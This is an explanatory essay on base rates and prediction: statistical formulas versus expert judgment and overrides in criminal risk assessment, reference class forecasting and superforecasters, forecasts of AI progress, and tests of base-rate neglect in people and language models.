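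Experts usually know which facts are good signs and which are bad, which should be enough if rough weights will do, but they apply their weights inconsistently. Researchers have shown this by collecting an expert's ratings of, say, a hundred past cases and fitting a formula that predicts the ratings from the facts, without using the outcomes. The expert's judgments then divide into a weighted sum of the facts, a steady remainder that might reflect intuition about how facts interact, and random variation. Dawes and colleagues report that only the weighted sum is related to the outcomes. If it accounts for 70 percent of the variance in the ratings and the formula's predictions correlate .30 with the outcome, the expert's own ratings correlate only .25. The formula predicts better because it applies the expert's average weights to every case.

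Consistency alone isn't enough, since an advisor that always answers with the base rate is perfectly consistent but doesn't separate one case from another. A sum of points separates the cases but doesn't give a probability. To get one, somebody has to check how often people with each score had the outcome, or at least set the average prediction equal to the base rate.

Courts still rely on this kind of formula. According to *Man and machine* (2026), most risk assessment tools in use worldwide appear to use older statistical methods rather than machine learning. The PSA, an American pretrial tool, appears to take its weights from a logistic regression whose results the designers rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier.

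A formula treats like cases alike, but as noted in the previous section, an equally valid formula might give the same person a different risk estimate. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines this problem in RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. A prisoner's score may be consistent and still depend partly on which of several equally good models someone chose.

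### Were the comparisons fair?

In most of the studies, the experts had more information than the formulas, although experts complained of the opposite. In Sarbin's 1943 study, a formula predicted the grades of college freshmen from a test score and high school grades. The counselors had both of these, plus further tests, an eight-page form about each student, and an interview. They matched the formula for women and did worse for men. A loss like this is hard to dismiss because the experts had extra information. If they had won, nobody could tell whether they combined the facts better or knew more of them. Dawes and colleagues find that the few wins for doctors mostly have this problem, since the doctors had examined the patients and the formula had not.

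An expert with extra information may still be worth listening to. Dawes and colleagues mention a 1990 study of business forecasts by Blattberg and Hoch, who recommended "50% model and 50% manager" because the managers had information that the models lacked. Dawes and colleagues would rather add that information to the model and use data to determine its weight. That is probably better where a company can do it, but a founder who asks about one restaurant can't wait for the data.

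Many of the formulas were crude, which strengthens the case for the method because better formulas should have beaten the experts by more. Grove and Meehl found that formulas with fitted weights outperformed simple sums, so the weights matter somewhat. They also reply to clinicians who doubt that a formula from another hospital will work in theirs. If the formula is 20 percent more accurate than clinicians elsewhere and loses 10 percent in the new hospital, it is still more accurate than they are.

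Formulas may have won because the outcomes studied suited them. Researchers can compare formulas with experts only where the same kind of case keeps recurring and somebody records how each one turned out, as with grades, arrests and bankruptcies. Dawes and colleagues answer that the subjects range from military training to heart attacks, and that nobody has found a field where experts reliably win, "and not for want of trying". The outcomes weren't easy to predict either, since the best formulas in most of the studies reached correlations of only .3 or .4. This is a good answer to the charge that researchers picked easy contests. But we can learn little from it about questions without a record, such as whether two particular countries will go to war for the first time, because no one has a tested formula for those.

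The parole study has the same gap as the lender's records in the previous section, since nobody learned what the rejected prisoners would have done if released. The interviewers may have been good at spotting the worst risks. Dawes and colleagues dismiss this possibility because critics need a new excuse for each study. That seems too quick, as this excuse applies wherever experts control whose outcomes become visible. But the board refused only about 15 percent of the prisoners, so the ratings should still have predicted something about the prisoners it released.

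Formulas can be revised as results come in, whereas few psychologists check years later whether their prognoses came true. This weakens the critics' other complaint, that formulas are rigid. A 1980 study by Rubin covered 82 law schools, which predict students' performance from college grades and an admission test. The weights could come from each school's own records, the average of all the schools, or shrinking each school's weights toward that average. The shrunken weights generally predicted new results best.

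One objection to formulas is that each person is unique and statistics describe only groups. Grove and Meehl answer this by asking the reader to imagine a dictator who forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette with a choice of two revolvers. One has bullets in one of its six chambers and the other has bullets in five. The prisoner will play only once and will either live or die, but the choice of revolver clearly still matters.

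### The broken leg

Meehl's 1954 book contains the best-known argument for departing from a formula. In his example, a sociologist has an equation that predicts who will go to the cinema on a given night, and it gives Professor X a 90 percent chance of going on Friday. If the sociologist then learns that Professor X broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast, the estimate should clearly change.

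Bayes' rule shows how unusual this evidence is. Before the news, the odds that Professor X stays home are 1 to 9. If the cast cuts the chance of going to 1 percent, the odds of staying home become 99 to 1. This change requires a likelihood ratio of 99 × 9, or 891. People who stay home would have to be about 900 times as likely to be in a hip cast as people who go to the cinema, which is believable. The positive drug test in the first section had a ratio of 9.5, and evidence of that strength would lower the chance of going only from 90 percent to 49 percent.

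| Formula's prediction | Likelihood ratio against it needed to reach 50% | Needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 149 |
| 75% | 3 | 297 |
| 90% | 9 | 891 |
| 99% | 99 | 9,801 |

A fact therefore has to be close to decisive to reverse a formula's confident prediction, while fairly ordinary evidence can reverse a 60 percent prediction. An advisor that states probabilities can often adjust its estimate without reversing the prediction. If it learns something about a person that is twice as common among people who stay home, it can lower its estimate that the person will go out from 90 percent to 82.

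The fact also has to be true. Suppose the sociologist has only heard a rumor about the leg. A real cast would make the trip impossible, but if the rumor is false, the chance of going is still 90 percent. For the estimate to fall to 1 percent, the rumor must be at least 98.9 percent likely to be true. If it is 80 percent likely, the estimate falls only to 18 percent. An AI advisor usually hears such facts from the user and can't check them, so this condition will often be the hardest to meet.

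Finally, the formula must not already include the fact. Suppose a parole formula starts at odds of 1 to 9 and triples them because of a prisoner's past convictions, which gives a 25 percent risk. If an officer then reads the file, finds the convictions alarming and triples the odds again, the estimate rises to 50 percent because the convictions have been counted twice. A fact that is new to the formula but closely related to something in it can also be partly counted twice.

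Most supposed broken legs fail one of these conditions, as Grove and Meehl show with simple arithmetic. When the expert and the formula agree on a yes-or-no prediction, they are right equally often. Experts don't have the better record overall, so they can't be right in most of the cases where they disagree with the formula.

Grove and Meehl concede that this leaves room for some good overrides among many bad ones. Suppose an expert and a formula disagree on 200 of 1,000 cases, and the expert is right in 80 of those 200. Twenty of the 200 might involve real broken legs, with the expert right in 18. In the other 180, where the expert only weighed the usual facts unevenly, the expert would be right in 62. An advisor that departed from the formula only for the 20 broken legs would get 16 more cases right than the formula alone, and 56 more than the expert. Grove and Meehl therefore recommend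 a high threshold for overriding the formula instead of a ban. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the idea.

Facts that look exceptional in one case are often common across many cases. Dawes found that a cutoff on grades and test scores would have removed 55 percent of the applicants a graduate admissions committee considered and rejected, and none of those it accepted. The next year, Dawes told the committee that it would see only applicants above the cutoff, but secretly passed along any below it who had some particular strength. The committee rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each one, an applicant above the cutoff had a comparable strength.

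### What happens when people override formulas

In early experiments, people did badly when they overrode a statistical rule. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people which of two baseball players had won an award, and correctly told them that the player on the higher-placed team had won 70 percent of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups would have done better if they had always followed it.

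*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger test, covering 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States. Probation officers score each person on 15 predictors, and the total assigns one of four risk levels, which the officer may override. Officers overrode 10.6 percent of the levels, nearly always upward, and the adjusted levels predicted rearrest less well than the original ones. An earlier federal study of 58,524 assessments found that people with overrides reoffended at about the same rate as others at their original level, so on average the overrides had added no information about who would reoffend.

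Factors other than the officers' judgment may explain some of this. Just over half of the overrides followed policies for certain groups, mainly people convicted of sex offenses. Such policies may be based more on how serious a new crime would be than on how likely it is. Closer supervision may also prevent some offenses and reveal others. In Ohio, where officials overrode 7 percent of the assessments of young offenders, the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant.

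Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got around the problem in the parole study. They studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, who see an algorithm's risk scores and recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant. By law, the judges may consider only the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. A judge might override the algorithm simply to release fewer people, so the study compared the two at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, the study compared that with releasing the 80 percent with the lowest scores. Some of those people had stayed in jail, so nobody could observe what they would have done if released. But cases reach judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whom other judges had released.

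The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent beat it. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

The good judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker judges did, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the good judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave far more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which the algorithm doesn't use. An out-of-state address is easy to verify, but it fails the test of strength because it predicts little.

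The good judges used facts much less decisive than a broken leg. A skilled person can apparently benefit from such evidence, at least where the formula leaves plenty of uncertainty. But it is hard to know who is skilled. Years of experience didn't distinguish the good judges from the rest, and anyone who assumes they are in the top tenth will be wrong nine times out of ten. An advisor can find out whether it is skilled by recording the formula's prediction next to its own adjusted one and scoring both once the outcomes are known.

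### Language models as experts and as observers

A language model's predictions aren't actuarial just because it runs on a computer. Grove and Meehl made this point about the automated test reports of their day, which could contain interpretations that no one had checked against outcomes. A language model that reads a case and states a probability works much as the parole interviewers did. It doesn't apply a fixed list of weights to the facts, and rewording the case description can change its answer.

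*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) includes a test on criminal defendants. The researchers first grouped the defendants by the risk of reoffending that a random forest (an average of many decision trees) predicted from the recorded facts. They then checked whether an LLM's predictions explained anything more about who reoffended, since the LLM might have learned about crime in general from its training. The predictions added nothing. But the recorded facts predicted little, and even prior record, which usually matters, didn't matter here. The LLM therefore had hardly any chance to show skill, and we can't tell from this test how it would do with richer files.

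An LLM can also take the pathologists' role and leave the adding up to a formula. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) describes this approach at a low-security correctional facility where background facts again predicted little. The researchers used AI to turn language exchanges into measurements, which they analyzed with standard statistical methods. These measurements strongly predicted reoffending. Unlike in the test on defendants, the AI had new information about the individuals. Dawes and colleagues recommended something close to this in 1993, when they urged clinicians to put their impressions into the formula and use the outcomes to determine how much weight each one deserves.

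## How do the best human forecasters use base rates?

No tested formula predicts whether a particular tram line will stay within its budget or a particular government will fall by March, so people forecast such things by judgment. The best forecasters refer to base rates more often than others do. A short course that teaches this habit and several others makes ordinary forecasters somewhat more accurate. But some of the best forecasters in the world predicted much slower AI progress than occurred, which raises the question of whether base rates misled them.

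### The outside view and the inside view

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect past statistics. They call this the inside view, in which people forecast from the plan itself and from scenarios of how it will unfold. In the outside view, people set the details aside and forecast from how a class of similar cases turned out.

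Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a high school curriculum in Israel. The members' written estimates of how long the work would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. About 40 percent had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert also rated this team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and took eight years. The expert had already known about the other teams but hadn't used that knowledge in the first estimate.

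In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman explains that plans mislead people in this way because a big project can go wrong in many ways, most of them too improbable to anticipate. If a project faces 20 independent mishaps with a 5 percent chance each, the chance of at least one is 64 percent.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes reference class forecasting, a procedure for applying the outside view to public works. The planner picks a class of finished projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable, finds the distribution of their cost overruns, and places the new project in that distribution. Of the 172 road projects in Flyvbjerg's class, about half overran their estimates by no more than 15 percent, and 80 percent by no more than 32 percent. So a planner who estimates that a road will cost £100 million should budget £115 million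 for an even chance of staying within budget, and £132 million for an 80 percent chance. For rail projects, the additions needed for the same chances are 40 and 57 percent. Since August 2004, British local authorities seeking money for large transport projects have had to allow for optimism in this way.

The procedure uses more of the individual case than the phrase "outside view" suggests. People who studied this particular road produced the £100 million estimate, and the reference class shows only how far off such estimates usually are. An AI advisor could treat a builder's quote for a restaurant kitchen the same way if it had records of past quotes and final bills.

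The first recorded use concerned a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoter expected a base cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The consultants Ove Arup applied the rail figures and estimated that the budget should be £357 million for a 50 percent chance of staying within it and £400 million for an 80 percent chance. The rules allowed a smaller addition if the promoter had strong evidence of better risk management, but Arup thought the case for one was weak. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) states that, in general, an unbiased inside estimate should either match the outside view or come with clear evidence of why this project differs.

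*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls finding past projects with valid data the hardest and most time-consuming part of the method. Flyvbjerg also admits that cities competing for funds have a strong incentive to understate costs, and that a generous reserve may be spent simply because it is available.

*The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation* follows a Danish project worth 23.6 billion kroner that used reference class forecasting and still failed to meet its objectives. The article concludes that the method doesn't improve accuracy, because the biases of everyone involved in an estimate affect the result. One project is weak evidence for that, since a budget set at 80 percent certainty should be exceeded one time in five.

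### The Good Judgment Project

Geopolitical forecasters rarely have 172 finished examples to work from. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran tournaments in which university-based teams forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, which won, also ran experiments with its volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years. The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training. It then put the top 2 percent from the first year, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams of twelve for the second year.

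The table shows average Brier scores in the second year, grouped by when people made the forecast. The scores use Brier's original formula, so answering 50 percent to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
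| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Untrained people working alone began only a little better than a coin toss. Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as the untrained people were in its last, when much more was known. If luck had put the superforecasters in the top 2 percent, they should have fallen back toward the average in the second year, and they didn't. But by then they were working with other excellent forecasters, and teamwork helped ordinary forecasters too, so the table doesn't show how much of their accuracy came from their own skill and how much from their teammates' help.

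### Did the training work because of base rates?

The project tested its training in all four years by randomly assigning forecasters to a training group or a control group. The training took at most an hour and covered base rates and comparison classes (another name for reference classes), averaging, updating in proportion to the strength of new evidence, and common biases. Forecasters chose which of each year's 100 to 150 questions to answer, so the researchers compared scores within each question to keep anyone from gaining by choosing easy ones. The trained group's Brier scores were better than the control group's by 10 percent in the first year, 12 percent in the second, 6 percent in the third and 7 percent in the fourth.

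In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used in explaining a forecast. When the researchers considered all ten together, only the use of comparison classes was clearly associated with better scores. Two principles were associated with worse scores. One was the post-mortem, probably because people mostly conduct one after a forecast has gone badly. Comparison classes may likewise not have caused the better scores, since good forecasters may just be more likely to use them.

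Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, call the self-report evidence that Chang and colleagues published in 2016 "far from decisive" because people are poor judges of how they reached a conclusion. Karvetski's team trained a text classifier to detect comparison classes in forecasters' written explanations and ran it on several tournaments. The best forecasters mentioned comparison classes more often and weighed opposing arguments more. Training and teamwork both made people's explanations more like theirs. This method avoids relying on self-reports, but it doesn't show that using base rates caused the better forecasts, since people who look up base rates may also read more news or be better with numbers.

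Random assignment shows that the training as a whole helped, but not which part did, because no group received the lesson on base rates alone. The first year also included a course that taught people to imagine more possible futures and question their assumptions. That course improved scores by 11 percent, about as much as the course on probability, although Mellers and colleagues found the probability course better in a larger sample from the same year. Trained forecasters also made more forecasts per question that year, which accounted for part of their advantage. Some of the benefit may therefore come from any lesson that gets people to think harder and return to a question more often.

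### One question, step by step

Karvetski and colleagues quote a 2019 question about whether North Korea would launch a ballistic missile of medium or longer range between June 20 and September 30. One forecaster argued that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another pointed out that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017.

The second forecaster's fact can supply a reference class. The question covers 103 days, and at least five periods of that length had passed since the last launch. For no launches in five periods, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1 in 7, or 14 percent. A longer record can supply a second class. If launches occurred in 8 of the 20 such periods before 2018, its rate is 40 percent, and the two classes average 27 percent. A forecaster who thinks the pause reflects a change of policy should lean toward the recent class, and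 might start at 20 percent.

The forecaster then adjusts for the facts of the case. Kim's wish for attention was presumably as strong during the quiet months as during the years of launches, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should barely change the forecast. A public threat to resume testing would be more informative. If such threats are twice as common before a launch as at other times, a threat raises the odds from 1:4 to 2:4 and the forecast to 33 percent.

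After that, the forecast should change even if nothing happens. If a launch is equally likely on any day, a 33 percent chance for the whole period should fall to 18 percent once half of it has passed without one, and to about 10 percent after three quarters. Tournament rules kept each forecast active until the forecaster changed it and averaged the score over every day, so anyone who left 33 percent in place would have kept losing accuracy. News also calls for small changes. A report that is 1.5 times as likely to appear if a launch is coming as if one isn't would raise the forecast from 18 percent to 25. Five independent reports of that strength would raise it from 18 percent to 63, so small changes can add up to a large move away from the base rate.

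The Good Judgment Project averaged its volunteers' forecasts and then "extremized" them, which usually means pushing the average away from 50 percent, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. This adjustment is made because different people know different things. Suppose two forecasters start from a base rate of 20 percent and each learns a separate fact with a likelihood ratio of 2. Both say 33 percent and so does their average, but the two facts together justify 50 percent. Pushing the average away from 50 percent would make this forecast worse. It should move further from the base rate instead, which requires knowing the base rate.

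### When "outside view" means something else

The success of reference classes has given the phrase "outside view" a good reputation, and people now apply it to other methods too. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts or to popular opinion, correcting for a suspected bias by feel, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo roughly guesses that only a fifth of uses involve a reference class. The tournaments tested none of these other practices under that name, so a forecaster who says "on the outside view, this seems unlikely" may be using a method that the tournament results don't support. Kokotajlo recommends dropping the phrase and naming the specific method instead.

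A critical reviewer of the essay replies that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a useful distinction, and that asking people what they mean would be enough. Another reader still finds it helpful to distinguish between reasoning based on patterns and reasoning about mechanisms. Kokotajlo's advice seems better for an AI advisor, because a user can check "8 of 20 similar periods" but not "the outside view".

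Loose analogies cause similar trouble. Kokotajlo treats an analogy as a reference class held to lower standards, with fewer cases and weaker similarities. Comparing advanced AI to the industrial revolution, or to the arrival of a new species, gives only one case, which is hardly enough to estimate a frequency. An advisor can use such a comparison to decide what to look for, but if it turns the comparison into a percentage, it is making the number up.

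Base rates are even harder to use for new kinds of event. Kokotajlo quotes someone who argued that since nobody has seen the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly everything), any attempt to understand it must use the outside view. Kokotajlo answers that this is backwards, because the outside view works best where there are many past cases. Flyvbjerg concedes that choosing a reference class is harder for unfamiliar technologies, but argues that most projects that are new to their managers use methods someone else has tried.

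### The test of AI progress

AI progress is a good test of these objections because forecasters have made many predictions about it with specific dates, some of which have now passed. In 2022, a tournament on threats to humanity brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions. Four concerned AI benchmarks, including whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave it 24.6 percent.

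Later forecasts also predicted slower AI progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews 18 months of forecasts and finds that superforecasters and the public were the furthest off, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
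| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem around 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025 | AI scores 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Company leaders | Various advances within six months | Mostly within six to 18 months |

Superforecasters earned their name on geopolitical questions. AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on those questions, according to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Did superforecasters' habit of using base rates make their forecasts about AI less accurate?

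We can't tell from the forecasts alone how each person reasoned, but base rates could have led to either answer, depending on which past cases the forecaster compared an Olympiad gold to. Dramatic technical achievements seldom arrive within any given three years, so that comparison could have led to a forecast of 2 percent. A forecaster who instead compared it to AI benchmarks on which scores had begun to climb would have put the chance higher, because those scores usually keep climbing.

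Todd's account of his own errors suggests that they came from the choice of reference class. In early 2025, AI had been improving faster for about a year, and nobody knew whether that would last or progress would return to its earlier pace. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the two trends, and the faster one continued. Averaging was a reasonable response to the uncertainty, and one miss doesn't prove otherwise. But a forecast in the middle can hide what the forecaster believes. If one trend leads to a score of 20 percent and the other to 90, neither would produce the 55 percent that averaging gives. An advisor would tell the user more by giving both figures and the probability of each trend.

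Always trusting the fastest trend would not have worked either. In the 2022 tournament, the same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions involved slow-moving quantities or rare events, which favors such rules, so the results don't show how well the forecasters would do on AI alone. Still, they suggest that a forecaster should write down what both rules predict before reasoning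 about the details.

A trend can still mislead someone who reads it on the wrong scale. Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark is as large a step as one from 10 to 20. If a score goes from 2 to 4 percent in six months, adding two points every six months gives 10 percent after another year and a half, while doubling gives 32. (Doubling has to stop before 100 percent, so it suits only the early part of the climb.)

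Old data cause errors too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. But they expected three leading AI companies to have $16 billion in annualized revenue, and the total was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was partly out of date, since the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Their median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, and it grew about 4.8 times. The old starting figure and the low growth forecast each explain about half of the shortfall. They also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, forecasting 2 percent when the result was about 0.6 percent.

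The superforecasters' four misses on the 2022 benchmark questions are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, because faster progress in AI could decide all four questions. Multiplying their probabilities gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four outcomes, but that calculation assumes the questions were independent. The misses are also weak evidence of how superforecasters would do on elections or wars.

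Company leaders probably relied heavily on the inside view, since they knew their own plans, and they came closer than the superforecasters did. Todd suggests that stretching their six-month estimate to a range of six to 18 months would have worked well. Flyvbjerg corrects road budgets in a similar way, by keeping the insider's estimate and adjusting it by the usual error. An advisor could also correct the later dates in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they raised this to about 75 percent in July 2026. At 75 percent, 12 months of the scenario's progress takes 16 months. But this correction would rely on one forecast's record over about a year and a half, whereas the road planners had data from 172 roads.

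## Do people and language models neglect base rates?

The best forecasters refer to base rates more often than other people do, which suggests that most people refer to them too little. Psychologists have studied how people use base rates since the early 1970s, with short problems that state the base rate. On average, people give it less weight than Bayes' rule requires, though some give it almost the full weight. Language models that reason step by step now solve these problems nearly perfectly, but the problems supply numbers that an advisor normally has to find or estimate.

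### Lawyers, engineers and taxicabs

In an experiment that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1973, participants read short descriptions of people and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. One described Jack, a careful, conservative father of four who has no interest in politics and likes carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. One group learned that the descriptions came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, while the other learned that they came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers.

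We can't say exactly how likely Jack is to be an engineer, because we don't know how much more common his description is among engineers than among lawyers. But this likelihood ratio is the same for both groups, so it cancels out when we divide one group's odds by the other's. The prior odds that Jack is an engineer are 7:3 in the first group and 3:7 in the second, so the posterior odds should differ by a factor of (7/3)², or about 5.44. If the first group says 90 percent, the second should say about 62 percent. According to *Judgment under Uncertainty*, both groups gave essentially the same probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge by representativeness, meaning how closely Jack resembles their idea of an engineer, which doesn't depend on how many engineers there are.

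The taxicab problem also gives the likelihood ratio, so it has a single right answer. In Futility Closet's version, *The Taxicab Problem* (2019), 85 percent of a city's cabs are Green and 15 percent are Blue. A cab hits someone at night and drives off, and a witness says it was Blue. In tests under the same conditions, the witness identifies each color correctly 80 percent of the time.

If the witness looked at 100 of the city's cabs, they would correctly call 12 of the 15 Blue cabs Blue and mistakenly call 17 of the 85 Green cabs Blue. So of the 29 cabs the witness calls Blue, 12 are Blue, or 41 percent. Multiplying the prior odds of 15:85 by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives odds of 60:85, which is also 41 percent.

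People tend to answer about 80 percent, according to *Base-Rate Fallacy*, a university teaching slide. But 80 percent is the share of Blue cabs that the witness calls Blue, and the correct answer is the share of cabs called Blue that really are Blue.

### When people do use base rates

People don't neglect all base rates equally. Bar-Hillel (1980), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, argues that people rank information by how relevant it seems to the case and let the most relevant information dominate. The number of cabs of each color seems like background, whereas the witness saw this particular cab. Suppose the base rate were instead that Green cabs cause 85 percent of the city's taxi accidents. The arithmetic would stay the same, but the figure would seem relevant to this accident because it would suggest that Green drivers are reckless. Bar-Hillel found that people combine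 the base rate with other information when the two seem equally relevant.

Participants also have to believe that the experimenter drew Jack's description at random. If someone chose it because it sounds like an engineer, the 70 and the 30 are nearly useless. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank showed in *Presentation and Content* (1988) that people's use of the base rate in this problem depends on how the experiment presents the random sampling. Doubts about sampling are often reasonable outside the laboratory. For example, people who ask a chatbot about a headache are not a random sample of people with headaches.

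The wording of the numbers matters too. In 1995, the psychologists Gigerenzer and Hoffrage studied natural frequencies, which are counts of cases like the 12 and 17 cabs above. With percentages, a person has to work out

(0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20)

With natural frequencies, the calculation is just 12 / (12 + 17). These counts already include the base rate, because the 12 reflects how few Blue cabs the city has. Saying that the witness is right about "80 of every 100 Blue cabs and 80 of every 100 Green cabs" would not help, because those counts leave out how many cabs of each color there are. *CogBias* (2026), a study of biases in LLMs, cites research in which natural frequencies reduced base-rate neglect in both people and language models. An advisor can also use natural frequencies to explain the answer to a user who finds 41 percent hard to believe.

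In a 1996 review, the psychologist Jonathan Koehler argued that researchers had overstated the base rate fallacy, because people almost always give base rates some weight, and how much depends on the task. Koehler also objected to treating every departure from Bayes' rule as a mistake, since real base rates are often ambiguous or unreliable and few real decisions fit the formula as neatly as the cab problem does.

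Later results on the lawyers and engineers support Koehler's claim that people give base rates some weight. Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, averaged the original results with those of several replications. When a description fitted a profession, people put the probability of that profession at 81 percent if it was the majority and 67 percent if it was the minority. The odds differed by a factor of about 2, but Bayes' rule requires 5.44. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplying odds into adding, people moved about 40 percent as far as they should have.

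But few individuals may resemble that average. Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, point out that almost all the evidence came from problems with very low base rates and very accurate tests. They used a wider range of problems and analyzed each participant separately. One group almost entirely accounted for the base rate, and Bayes' rule best described their answers. Another group almost entirely ignored it, and their answers fitted a model that adds weighted numbers together. In the cab problem, for example, someone who gave nine tenths of the weight to the witness's 80 percent and one tenth to the base rate of 15 percent would answer 73.5 percent.

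### Three tasks for a language model

A language model can give a wrong probability by failing at any of three tasks: combining numbers the user supplies, recalling a base rate the user hasn't supplied, or judging how strong the evidence is. The cab problem requires only combining numbers. The question about Jack supplies the base rate but leaves the model to judge the description. A founder who asks about a noodle bar needs the model to do all three.

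In 2023 and 2024, researchers mostly gave models the classic puzzles, and their results conflicted. *CogBias* cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), Bini, Cong and colleagues asked 12 models from 2022 to 2024 the question about Jack, using three each from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each gave a rational answer in all 100 attempts, while Claude 3 Opus never did.

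Li and Rui used a similar problem about a professor called Jason, drawn from a group that was either 75 or 25 percent computer scientists, with the rest in the humanities. The odds that Jason is a computer scientist should differ by a factor of 9 between the two versions. When the description revealed nothing about his field, four of six models came close to that. When he sounded like a computer scientist, GPT-4o answered 78 percent for the first group and 74 percent for the second. Those answers imply likelihood ratios of 1.2 and 8.5 for the same description. If GPT-4o had used a ratio of 3 both times, it would have answered 90 and 50 percent. The other models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large and Llama 3 70B) did little better. Asking the models to "compute" the probability instead of "indicate" it was enough to make them work through Bayes' rule.

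GPT-4 passed Bini's test but failed Li and Rui's, probably because of the format. Bini and colleagues put both versions of the question in one prompt, which makes it easy to see that only the base rate has changed, while Li and Rui's prompt contained just one version. The puzzle about Jack is also famous, so a model may have learned the expected answer along with it. Much stronger models have since replaced all the models tested, so the old scores are mainly of historical interest.

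Bini and colleagues also tested for failure to regress toward the mean, the counterpart of base-rate neglect for quantities. They showed six models a chart of 40 past values and asked them to forecast the next ones. Each value in the series kept a fixed share of the previous value's distance from the average, plus random noise. If that share is 60 percent and the latest value is 50 points above average, the best forecast is 30 points above average for the next step and only about 4 points for the fifth. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash forecast values too close to the latest one, as people do. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were about right one step ahead but made the same mistake five steps ahead.

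### Combining numbers that someone supplies

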